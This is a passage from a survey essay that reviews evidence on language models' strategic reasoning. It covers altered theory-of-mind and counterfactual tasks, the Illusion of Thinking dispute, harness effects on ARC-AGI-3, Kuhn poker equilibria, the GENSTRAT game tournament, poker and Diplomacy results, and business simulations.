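| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |

The reasoning models did much better, but most of them still failed when a character could see where the object was. In one new story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower as soon as he came in. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* suggests that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A simpler explanation, which fits Claude's remark, is that it recognised the famous story and missed the alteration. Neither this paper nor Ullman's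 reports how often people get the altered stories wrong.

The failures may also have little to do with theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with this gap in common sense about objects could still reason correctly about what a rival knows from a press release.

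Models can look much stronger on unaltered tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 report that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks from earlier studies and beat them on tasks about irony and other non-literal language. However, GPT-4 was probably trained on those tasks and may have memorized their wording.

Wu and colleagues applied perturbation tests far more widely, changing a basic rule in each of 11 familiar tasks while keeping the reasoning much the same. In base-10 arithmetic, for example, 27 + 45 is 72. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 7 + 5 leaves 3 and the answer is 73. GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9. It answered 90 per cent of these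 questions correctly, so misunderstanding accounts for only a small part of the fall.

The pattern held in other fields. When the researchers told GPT-4 to count positions in a list from one instead of zero, its success rate on the affected programming problems fell from 82.5 to 40.5 per cent. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. Accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, even though GPT-4 could always say where the pieces started. The chess task is the closest in the study to strategy, but it tests knowledge of the rules rather than the choice of a good move.

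Wu and colleagues accept that people would probably also do worse in base 9 under time pressure. They expect people to recover with time to think, but did not test this. They also concede that some altered tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Most importantly, models that did better on the original tasks usually did better on the altered ones, so a model can both recite and reason. With sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent, against 99.9 per cent in base 10. Its score without examples had therefore understated what it could do after a short introduction to the new rule.

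A model's accuracy can also depend on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to continue internet text would do better when the right answer was a common sort of sentence, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding requires the same steps whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

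GPT-4 could make fluent errors when decoding shift ciphers. With a shift of 13, which is by far the most common online, it correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This could matter for strategy if Felin is right that the most valuable theories are ones most people reject, because a model biased towards likely text would be least reliable on those theories. Cipher tests cannot establish whether the bias extends to strategy.

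OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, still had this problem, but to a lesser degree. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first, a change that had lowered earlier models' accuracy. But when McCoy's team made a sorting task harder by using only words beginning with "i", o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. These results are two years old, and current models may have improved further. Researchers who study strategy now use similar precautions, such as disguising well-known business cases or generating new games.

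### Human tests and human abilities

Kosinski argues that if a model passes the tests psychologists use to detect theory of mind, either it has theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects this choice and argues that a test can be valid for children but not for a language model, because psychologists already know a good deal about how children arrive at their answers, and children have read far less than a model has.

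In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 attempted two similar arithmetic problems. The first was to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which gives 622.4. The second was to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which gives 490.2. A pupil who can solve the first should also be able to solve the second, so the conversion question is a reasonable test of a pupil's general arithmetic. GPT-4 answered the first correctly but gave 457.6 for the second. Since the first formula is common online and the second has no special use, the conversion question partly measured GPT-4's familiarity with one formula.

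Professional exam results can also be a poor guide to a model's general ability. People who pass a law or business exam usually have other skills that the exam does not test directly, such as noticing when a client has left something out, and examiners rely on this. Models learn differently from people, so a model's exam mark is weaker evidence that it has these other skills, and researchers have to test them separately.

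Some researchers think it should not matter how a model arrives at an answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* treats having a skill and reliably acting as if one had it as the same thing. That view is sensible for anyone who cares only about results, and it avoids arguments about whether machines really think. Even on this view, though, a single familiar test cannot show how a model will act when the situation changes. Wu and colleagues found that scores on original and altered tasks tend to rise together, which suggests that a model's score on a familiar test is informative, but less so than the same score would be for a person.

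### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a new argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size the researchers could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, the player must ferry pairs of people across a river in a small boat while keeping certain people apart.

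The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. The models also wrote less reasoning when the puzzles became too hard, although they had room to write more. The Apple researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the study had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. A complete answer to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle lists 32,767 moves, more than a model could fit in its permitted output. In a test the critics called preliminary, they asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and two other models solved the puzzle with very high accuracy. Contamination is a problem for this test too, because programming textbooks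 have long used the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise and the models may have remembered the program.

Output limits cannot explain the failures on smaller puzzles. In their response, the Apple researchers pointed out that eight discs need only 255 moves, well within the limit, and that the models typically made their first mistake at about move 40. With ten discs, the first mistake usually came within about 100 moves. To settle the matter, the researchers removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from the experiment.

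However, a small, constant error rate could account for much of the collapse without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model that makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would produce a perfect solution about 73 per cent of the time with five discs, about 8 per cent with eight, and almost never with ten. This would not explain why the models' reasoning became shorter on the hardest puzzles.

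More damagingly, the critics pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for the number of people, yet the Apple study had counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles to test the criticisms. With the impossible cases removed, the models could solve River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the answer in stages.

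Apple's evidence of a general limit was therefore weaker than it first appeared, but the models of mid-2025 did have difficulty carrying out long sequences of steps without a mistake. A strategist planning a product launch with hundreds of coordinated steps would want help that is reliable in this way. However, neither puzzle includes a competitor or an uncertain future, and the player can see the whole situation from the start.

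### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that publishes reasoning tests, built ARC-AGI-3 to avoid several of these problems. The test consists of small turn-based games that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), nobody had seen before, so it is hard for a model to remember the answers. Players get no instructions, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, so they have to work out the rules and the aim by experimenting, and then plan how to win. The scoring compares how many actions a system and human players need, so a system that wins only after hundreds of wasted moves gets little credit.

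When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game in the test, while the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on 3 September.

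The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats models from every developer alike. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's context, the text it can take into account at any moment. A long game produces a long record of moves and results, and a model may lose track of what it has learned unless software selects what to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) stresses that the two scores date from the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress from one model to the next.

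The Standard score is the better basis for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize uses it that way. *ARC Prize 2025* lists memory among the abilities that the games were supposed to test. If OpenAI's harness does part of the remembering, the higher score of 99.9 per cent measures the model and its software together, and someone who runs Astra with different software should not expect the same result. Another interpretation is that Astra could already solve nearly all the games and the Standard harness prevented it from doing so. On this view, the higher score is the fairer measure of what a customer could achieve, since customers can use OpenAI's software too.

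The difference of 37 percentage points is a reason for caution about studies of strategy, which often test a model with only one harness. A fair comparison with people also has to specify which notes, tools and colleagues each side could use.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI is much broader than any one test, requiring a system that could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and predicts that the foundation will need new versions as models improve. A perfect score would show that a system had closed the gap on one family of games, whose format had been public for six months when OpenAI released Astra. Neither ARC paper lists anticipating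 an opponent among the abilities the games require.

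## Games and negotiation: play against equilibrium and skilled humans

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, poker has an opponent who hides information and is trying to win. Researchers can calculate perfect play in small versions of poker, so they can measure how much a player loses from each bad decision. Most tests of language models at poker have matched them against each other or against specialised programs. The experiments with human players use other games.

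### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker that uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players, Ann and Ben, each put one chip in the pot and take one card, which the other cannot see. Ann acts first. She can bet one more chip or check (pass without betting). If she bets, Ben can call by matching her chip, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, Ben can check too or bet one chip. If he bets, Ann must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

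Suppose Ann always bets with a King and never with anything else. Once Ben realises this, he folds whenever she bets, and her best card never wins more than the one chip he put in at the start. If she sometimes bets with a Jack as well, Ben can no longer fold every Queen safely. Bluffing can also win the pot outright. As *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (2020) explains, Ben may take the Jack for a King and fold a better card.

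How often Ann should bluff follows from Ben's choice when he holds a Queen and she has bet. Folding loses the one chip he has already put in. Calling wins two chips if she has the Jack and loses two if she has the King. If p is the probability that she has the Jack, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, on average. When p is 1/4, that equals the −1 he gets by folding. Ann is as likely to receive a Jack as a King, so she makes calling and folding equally good for Ben by betting with a Jack one-third as often as with a King. He should always fold his Queens if she bluffs less than that, and always call if she bluffs more.

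*AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the full set of equilibrium strategies. Ann bets a Jack with some probability α between 0 and 1/3, bets a King with probability 3α, and never bets a Queen. If she checks and Ben bets, she folds a Jack, calls with a King, and calls with a Queen with probability 1/3 + α. Ben has only one equilibrium strategy. He calls a bet with a Queen one time in three, and after a check he bluffs with a Jack one time in three. He always bets or calls with a King. When α is 1/3, the six possible deals have these average results.

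| Ann's card | Ben's card | Ann's average result in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

In the first row, Ann bluffs a third of the time. Ben calls one bluff in three and wins two chips, and folds to the other two and loses one chip each time, so her bluffs break even. When she doesn't bluff, she loses one chip, so she loses an average of two-thirds of a chip on this deal. The six results add up to −1/3, and the deals are equally likely, so Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand for every permitted value of α. She is at a disadvantage because Ben sees her choice before he makes his own.

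If Ann always bets her Kings but never bluffs, a good opponent can make her lose at least 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice what she would lose with optimal play, even if she plays her Queens as well as possible. To avoid this extra loss without bluffing, she has to check every card, including Kings, and let Ben decide whether to bet.

Regret is the payoff a decision loses compared with the best available one. Suppose again that Ben has a Queen and Ann has bet. If she never bluffs, calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so calling has a regret of one chip. If she bets every Jack as well as every King, calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip, so folding has a regret of one chip. If she bluffs once for every three bets with a King, both choices lose one chip on average, so neither has any regret.

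If Ann sticks to the equilibrium, Ben could therefore fold every Queen and have zero regret. But if Ann noticed, she could bluff with every Jack and win 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. To prevent this, Ben has to be unpredictable. A test that measures only his regret against an equilibrium player would not show that he can be exploited this way.

### GENSTRAT's generated games

A language model may have memorized the solution to Kuhn poker, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) also gives a solution for larger decks. The generator that Shadarevian and colleagues built for GENSTRAT creates new games instead. It varies the deck, the number of private cards and the order of betting, and can add auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at an opponent's hand. Software rejected about five in six of the 12,351 games the generator produced, for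 instance because deals went on too long or one seat had too large an advantage.

One of the games uses eight cards. Each player receives three cards and ten chips, and puts three of the chips into the pot at the start. After a round of betting, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw another card and can bet again. If either player holds a pair, both simultaneously choose to press, hold or bluff. The highest total wins, but a pair of Jacks adds three points and each King subtracts three. A good player must plan several stages ahead and keep track of what both sides know.

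The researchers measured each game on five scales, which they call complexity axes. They calculated the scores from simulated games between simple programs, without using any results from language models.

| Axis | A game scores highly if |
|---|---|
| State space | A player can face a very large number of different situations |
| Temporal contingency | The best action now depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds |
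| Opponent dependence | The best action depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | A player gains a lot by planning around their own cards |
| Precision | A slightly wrong action, such as a bet one step too large, is costly |

The researchers chose 50 games from 2,000 accepted ones, selecting them to be as different from one another as possible. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Paired models played each deal twice, swapping seats so that neither benefited from a better position. After the researchers removed failed and incomplete matches, 40,412 remained.

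To rank the models, Shadarevian and colleagues used the chip margin, which is one player's gain minus the other's. A player who wins three chips has a margin of six, because the opponent has lost three. They then found the ratings that best fitted the equation y = αᵢ − αⱼ + error, where y is model i's margin against model j, and αᵢ and αⱼ are their ratings. The ratings add up to zero, so a model with a positive rating is better than the average entrant.

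| Model | Rating in chips per game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
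| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The ratings imply a margin of 3.28 chips between Astra and Llama, so Astra would win about 1.6 chips from Llama per deal. Astra's lead over the next three models is too small to be certain, especially as each of the September entrants met only three to five opponents. In the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Some of that growth came from higher stakes, and when the researchers adjusted for them, it fell from 70 per cent to 35.

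The ranking also predicted results in games outside the original 50. The researchers drew ten new games and recorded their predictions before any match. The predicted order of the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match. They then built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlations for the individual games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and the correlation for all six together was 0.95. General ability, as measured by a popular chat leaderboard, could not explain this result. The models that won at betting games evidently had some skill that carried over to other kinds of games.

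### Play against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues had ten of the models play 1,080 matches against equilibrium, or perfect, play in the 27 games that the researchers could solve. Each model played both seats of every deal, which cancelled out any seat advantage, so the best possible average result was to break even. The five strongest models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.28. They roughly broke even, though the interval doesn't rule out a small loss. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

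The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions from the tournament. Astra chose an action with zero regret 99.1 per cent of the time. For the leading models as a group, the figure fell from 98 per cent on the easiest third of the games to 93 per cent on the hardest third. But most of the hardest games are too large to solve, so the 93 per cent figure comes from only two of the 16 games in that third. How close the models come to perfect play on the other 14 is unknown.

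The models were predictable. The researchers gave each model ten attempts at each situation where the equilibrium requires a player to choose at random between two or more actions. Astra changed its answer in only 9 per cent of these situations. An opponent who knew exactly how Astra behaved in them could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from it, assuming Astra played perfectly everywhere else. The average for the top group was 0.06 chips. The models therefore lost little by being predictable in these games, but they could lose more in a game where bluffing matters more.

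Equilibrium play is also not always the most profitable. In one three-card game, the equilibrium requires a player to bluff with a Jack nine times in 13. Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called with a Queen every time, and each bluff lost Astra six chips. Astra made the same mistake as someone who guesses 0 in the beauty contest, which is to play the equilibrium against opponents who don't. GPT-5.4 always folded Queens in the same game, which happened to be correct because the other models almost never bluffed.

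GENSTRAT gave the models little chance to learn how their opponents played. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches and did not know whom they were playing. In a separate experiment, the opponent was a program with a fixed strategy, and some models received a full description of it. The description improved their results by 0.72 chips per game. In five games that the researchers could solve, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the program almost perfectly when they had the description. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it, and Sonnet scored 1.01 with it and 0.71 without it. (Scores just above 1 come from sampling error.) The experiment did not test whether the models could work out an opponent's strategy over a series of hands, as a professional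 poker player would try to do.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another model scored 9,778 of their explanations for how much each discussed the player's own cards, later stages of the deal, and the opponent. Models whose explanations said more about their cards or later stages won more chips in games where those things mattered most. Discussion of the opponent had no such association. GENSTRAT's scores may therefore mainly reflect calculation and planning rather than anticipating other people, which is central to strategic reasoning.

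The tournament had no human players, so it does not show whether Astra's 99.1 per cent is better than a professional would achieve in an unfamiliar game with the rulebook at hand.

### Poker against specialised programs

Full-sized poker has a much longer record of human play. In heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five cards on the table, and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has more than 10^164 possible positions, far too many to solve exactly, but specialised programs can play it better than the best people. In 2017 one of them, Libratus, beat four leading professionals by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before they see their cards.

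*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models against a poker program that plays close to an equilibrium. The researchers work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training and owns the program. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. The researchers adjusted the scores for luck with a method that needs about a tenth as many hands as counting chips would.

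In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same opponent, with help from human experts. Experienced players wrote a library of advice covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. During play, software identifies the model's situation, shows it only the relevant advice and removes unreasonable actions. The model then chooses from the remaining actions.

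| Player | Result against GTO Wizard's program, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| A program that always folds when it cannot check | −64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Slumbot, the champion poker program of 2018 | −19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with the PokerSkill library | −5.7 |

GPT-4 lost more at poker than it would have by folding every hand. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 was losing at about the same rate as a program that had won the main computer poker competition, though the margins of error in these tests are several big blinds wide. PokerSkill then cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half.

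None of these players was human. Provost and colleagues mention that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but professionals earn that by playing people who make mistakes, so it doesn't show how they would do against GTO Wizard's program. Professionals' loss to Libratus is a closer comparison. It is similar to the losses of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, which makes it plausible that current models are approaching professional standard. But Libratus may have been easier or harder to play against than GTO Wizard's program. Li's title uses the phrase "expert-level poker", and the paper's evidence for this is that the assisted models lost less than Slumbot did.

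The scores may also overstate the models' skill, because GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues distinguish mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium opponent, as Ben would by calling with a Jack, from reasonable actions taken with the wrong frequency, as Ben does when he folds every Queen. Only an opponent who notices the pattern can profit from the wrong frequencies, so the benchmark does not detect them. GPT-5.3 clearly had such patterns. When the opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, the model raised again only with its best hands, so a human player could have noticed this and folded to the second raise.

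The models lost some chips by misreading their cards rather than through poor strategy. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were of the same suit in about 2 per cent of hands. In an example that Li and colleagues repeat from the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven and had three fours with the shared cards, but described its hand as a worthless king and queen. People seldom make such mistakes. Better software around the model could correct them, and PokerSkill works partly by identifying the model's hand for it.

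Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined the models' reasoning as well as their results. They tested older models, up to OpenAI's o4-mini, at two simpler forms of poker against four traditional algorithms. The algorithms that approximate an equilibrium beat every model. In Limit Texas Hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, o4-mini lost 117 chips to such an algorithm over 100 games. It won 111 chips from one of the other algorithms and lost 105 to another. Luck probably had a large effect on each result over so few games.

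Lin and colleagues found that models repeatedly relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and took actions that did not follow from their reasoning. GPT-4o folded a king and a ten because it thought the hand was weak, although the hand would win about 60 per cent of the time. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly explained that it should fold a three and a ten, and then raised. GPT-4.1-mini graded samples of each model's reasoning for these faults from 0 to 2, where 2 was best, and o4-mini averaged about 1.7. The "professional" score of 2 came from 20 examples of reasoning that the researchers prepared, and no professional took part.

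The most effective remedy was letting the model consult a poker solver, a program that calculates equilibrium moves. A small model that had lost 101 chips to the equilibrium algorithm in Limit Texas Hold'em lost only 5 after it was trained to use a solver. The solver was then choosing the difficult moves, and the model was mainly explaining them. That is fine for someone who wants good poker advice, but an appliance maker considering heat pumps has no such solver, because nobody knows the payoffs or the full list of moves.

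### Chess and Werewolf in Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, run Game Arena, a public contest for language models that began with chess in 2025. The final rankings come from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the top two models at both chess and Werewolf.

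The chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and three well-known poker players were commentators at the launch, where models played each other. Game Arena ranks chess models by Elo rating, a system that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 200 points predicts about 76 per cent of the available points. Adding 500 to every rating would not change the predictions. Ratings from games among models can therefore rank the models, but they do not show how a model compares with a grandmaster unless somebody links them to the human scale, for example by having models play people with known ratings.

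Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, sees evidence of strategic reasoning in the models' references to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety as they play. These are the right things to consider, but they are also standard in chess manuals, and Lin and colleagues found that a model can describe a good plan and then make a different move. Familiarity is a particular problem in chess, where GPT-4 did barely better than guessing about which opening moves were legal after Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops.

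Werewolf is closer to politics or business because players have to judge what others say. Kelly reports that the leading models noticed when a player's public claims did not match their votes, and used the mismatch to build agreement with their teammates. A model that draws the role of werewolf also has to lie convincingly. But the models were trying to deceive other models, and people might be harder or easier to fool.

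### Repeated games with human partners

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play simple two-player games for several rounds against each other, against fixed strategies and against human participants. Repetition changes the strategy because players can reward or punish what the other did earlier.

GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-4 cooperated until its partner betrayed it, and after a single betrayal it never cooperated again. This strategy protects a player from exploitation, but it also means that one mistake can end cooperation permanently. Two companies that followed it could end up in a price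 war because one of them misprinted a price in an advertisement.

GPT-4 did worse at coordination. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Suppose that when they go to the same event, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7, and that both earn nothing if they go to different events. If they take turns choosing, each averages 8.5 points per round, which most people would think fair. GPT-4 kept choosing the event it preferred, even when its partner was plainly alternating. It could predict the partner's next choice when the researchers asked, but it did not use the prediction.

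The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and it coordinated better, including with people. As with arithmetic, GPT-4 had the ability but needed a prompt to use it. The experiment tested how well GPT-4 coordinated with ordinary people as partners and did not compare it with skilled negotiators. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

### Diplomacy and bargaining

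The best-known result against people in a negotiation game dates from 2022, when researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an anonymous online Diplomacy league. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They talk privately in pairs, write down their moves at the same time and may break any promise. Cicero played 40 games, scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents were enthusiasts of varying ability, so the result places Cicero among strong amateurs.

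Cicero's strategy came from a planning module separate from its language model. The module used the board and the conversation to predict what all seven players would do, and chose both Cicero's moves and the moves it would try to get others to make. The language model, which Meta trained on records of Diplomacy games, turned these plans into messages, and other software discarded messages that made no sense or would give too much away. Li and colleagues cite Cicero as an early example of combining a language model with strategic planning. Cicero showed that a machine could negotiate successfully with people who did not know they were dealing with one, but it is weak evidence about what a general-purpose language model can do alone.

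GENSTRAT tested current models without a planning module in a negotiation game, one of its six additional games. Two players bargained over a four-issue contract. Each knew what the terms were worth to them but not to the other player, and both could make nonbinding claims. Models that did better in the betting games also tended to earn more for themselves in the negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Betting performance was less closely related to the total value the two sides created together, with a correlation of 0.54.

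Weaker models also made the more basic mistake of sometimes accepting a contract that was worth less to them than walking away. With one exception, Shadarevian and colleagues saw this only among the five weaker models. This suggests that leading models can avoid plainly bad deals, at least when the rules state what each term is worth. In real contract negotiations, people often have to work out those values during the talks. And since both sides were models, the game did not show whether a model could get a good price from an experienced human buyer.

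### Persuading people

The strongest evidence that AI systems can outperform accomplished people comes from persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both groups are much more demanding comparisons than survey participants or students. Donations are also a better measure than a questionnaire, because people may say they have changed their minds without acting on it.

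How much of this counts as strategic reasoning depends on how the persuader succeeds. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic reasoning much as Kader and Lee do, as reasoning that requires foreseeing what the other party will do. It excludes Twenty Questions because the player has to deduce the answer from replies to questions but does not have to anticipate the other person's actions.

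One example of a competitive conversation is a version of the word game Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it before saying it by accident. If the attacker steers the conversation too obviously, the defender will guess the word, so the attacker has to keep track of what the defender suspects. The defender has to consider why the attacker has brought up a subject.

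Persuasion can resemble either game. A canvasser who notices that someone distrusts large charities, expects them to ask where the money goes, and has an answer ready is reasoning strategically. A debater who leaves out a strong argument because it would invite a stronger reply is also reasoning strategically. But a persuader can also succeed by knowing more relevant facts, writing more clearly or being more patient. Language models have all these advantages, and none of them requires a prediction about the listener. A message that works equally well on everyone may not need one either.

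Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of skill are related. Wang and colleagues trained two fairly small models on Taboo and a cooperative guessing game, using a method that accounts for how the other player will adapt. Both models then did better on a separate set of strategic tasks than models with standard training. Practice at anticipating a partner in conversation thus seems to help with other strategic tasks, though the study did not require the models to change a person's mind.

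Most people who are asked for money also differ from a strategic opponent in that they may refuse, but usually have no reason to hide their intentions or mislead the person asking. An appliance maker could use a persuasive model to convince installers that its heat pumps are worth recommending. The same model might be much less useful for predicting whether a rival will cut its prices, because the rival has good reason to keep its plans secret.

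## Business simulations compared with students and managers

Business schools use simulations to let students run a company for several simulated years without risking real money. Each year, the students set prices and budgets, and the software calculates how customers respond. Language models can play the same simulations, so researchers can compare them with people who faced the same decisions.

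### The Back Bay Battery simulation

Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a popular exercise in courses on strategy and innovation. Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, was one of its two designers. According to this theory, successful companies often fail because they keep improving the products their current customers want and neglect an initially weaker technology that later overtakes them.

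The player spends eight simulated years as general manager of a battery maker. At the start, about 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from absorbed glass mat batteries, a mature technology, and about 20 per cent from supercapacitors, an emerging one. Its batteries go into cars, warehouse equipment and the backup units that keep computers running in a power cut. Each group of customers cares about different things, such as how much energy a battery holds or how quickly it recharges.

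Every year the player studies sales figures, customer preferences and market news, then sets 14 numbers. For each of the two technologies, the player chooses a sales forecast, a price, and five research budgets for improving different aspects of performance or cost.

The forecasts matter because a player can spend no more than 3 per cent of predicted revenue on research. Predicting higher sales raises that limit, but the player is fired at once if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in any year. The player is also fired if sales are more than 20 per cent short for more than three years, or if the division loses money three years in a row.

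Suppose the company will sell $200 million worth of batteries at current prices. An accurate forecast allows $6 million of research. A forecast of $300 million allows $9 million, but sales then fall 33 per cent short, and the manager can keep the job for only three years with shortfalls that large. A forecast of $400 million allows $12 million, but the manager is fired that same year.

Around the fourth year, foreign competition drives down sales of the older batteries. The player can limit the decline by lowering production costs and timing price cuts well, but cannot prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of research on the features that customers find lacking. A single year's investment almost never pays off, but once the technology is good enough for a group of customers, sales can grow very quickly.

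A player who spends only on the older batteries can earn a high total profit but usually ends with a weaker company than at the start. A player who moves to supercapacitors too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The best results usually come from making the older batteries cheaper to produce while investing modestly and steadily in supercapacitors from the beginning. An appliance maker considering heat pumps has a similar problem, but without the simulation's guarantee that the new technology will succeed.

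### Disguising a well-known case

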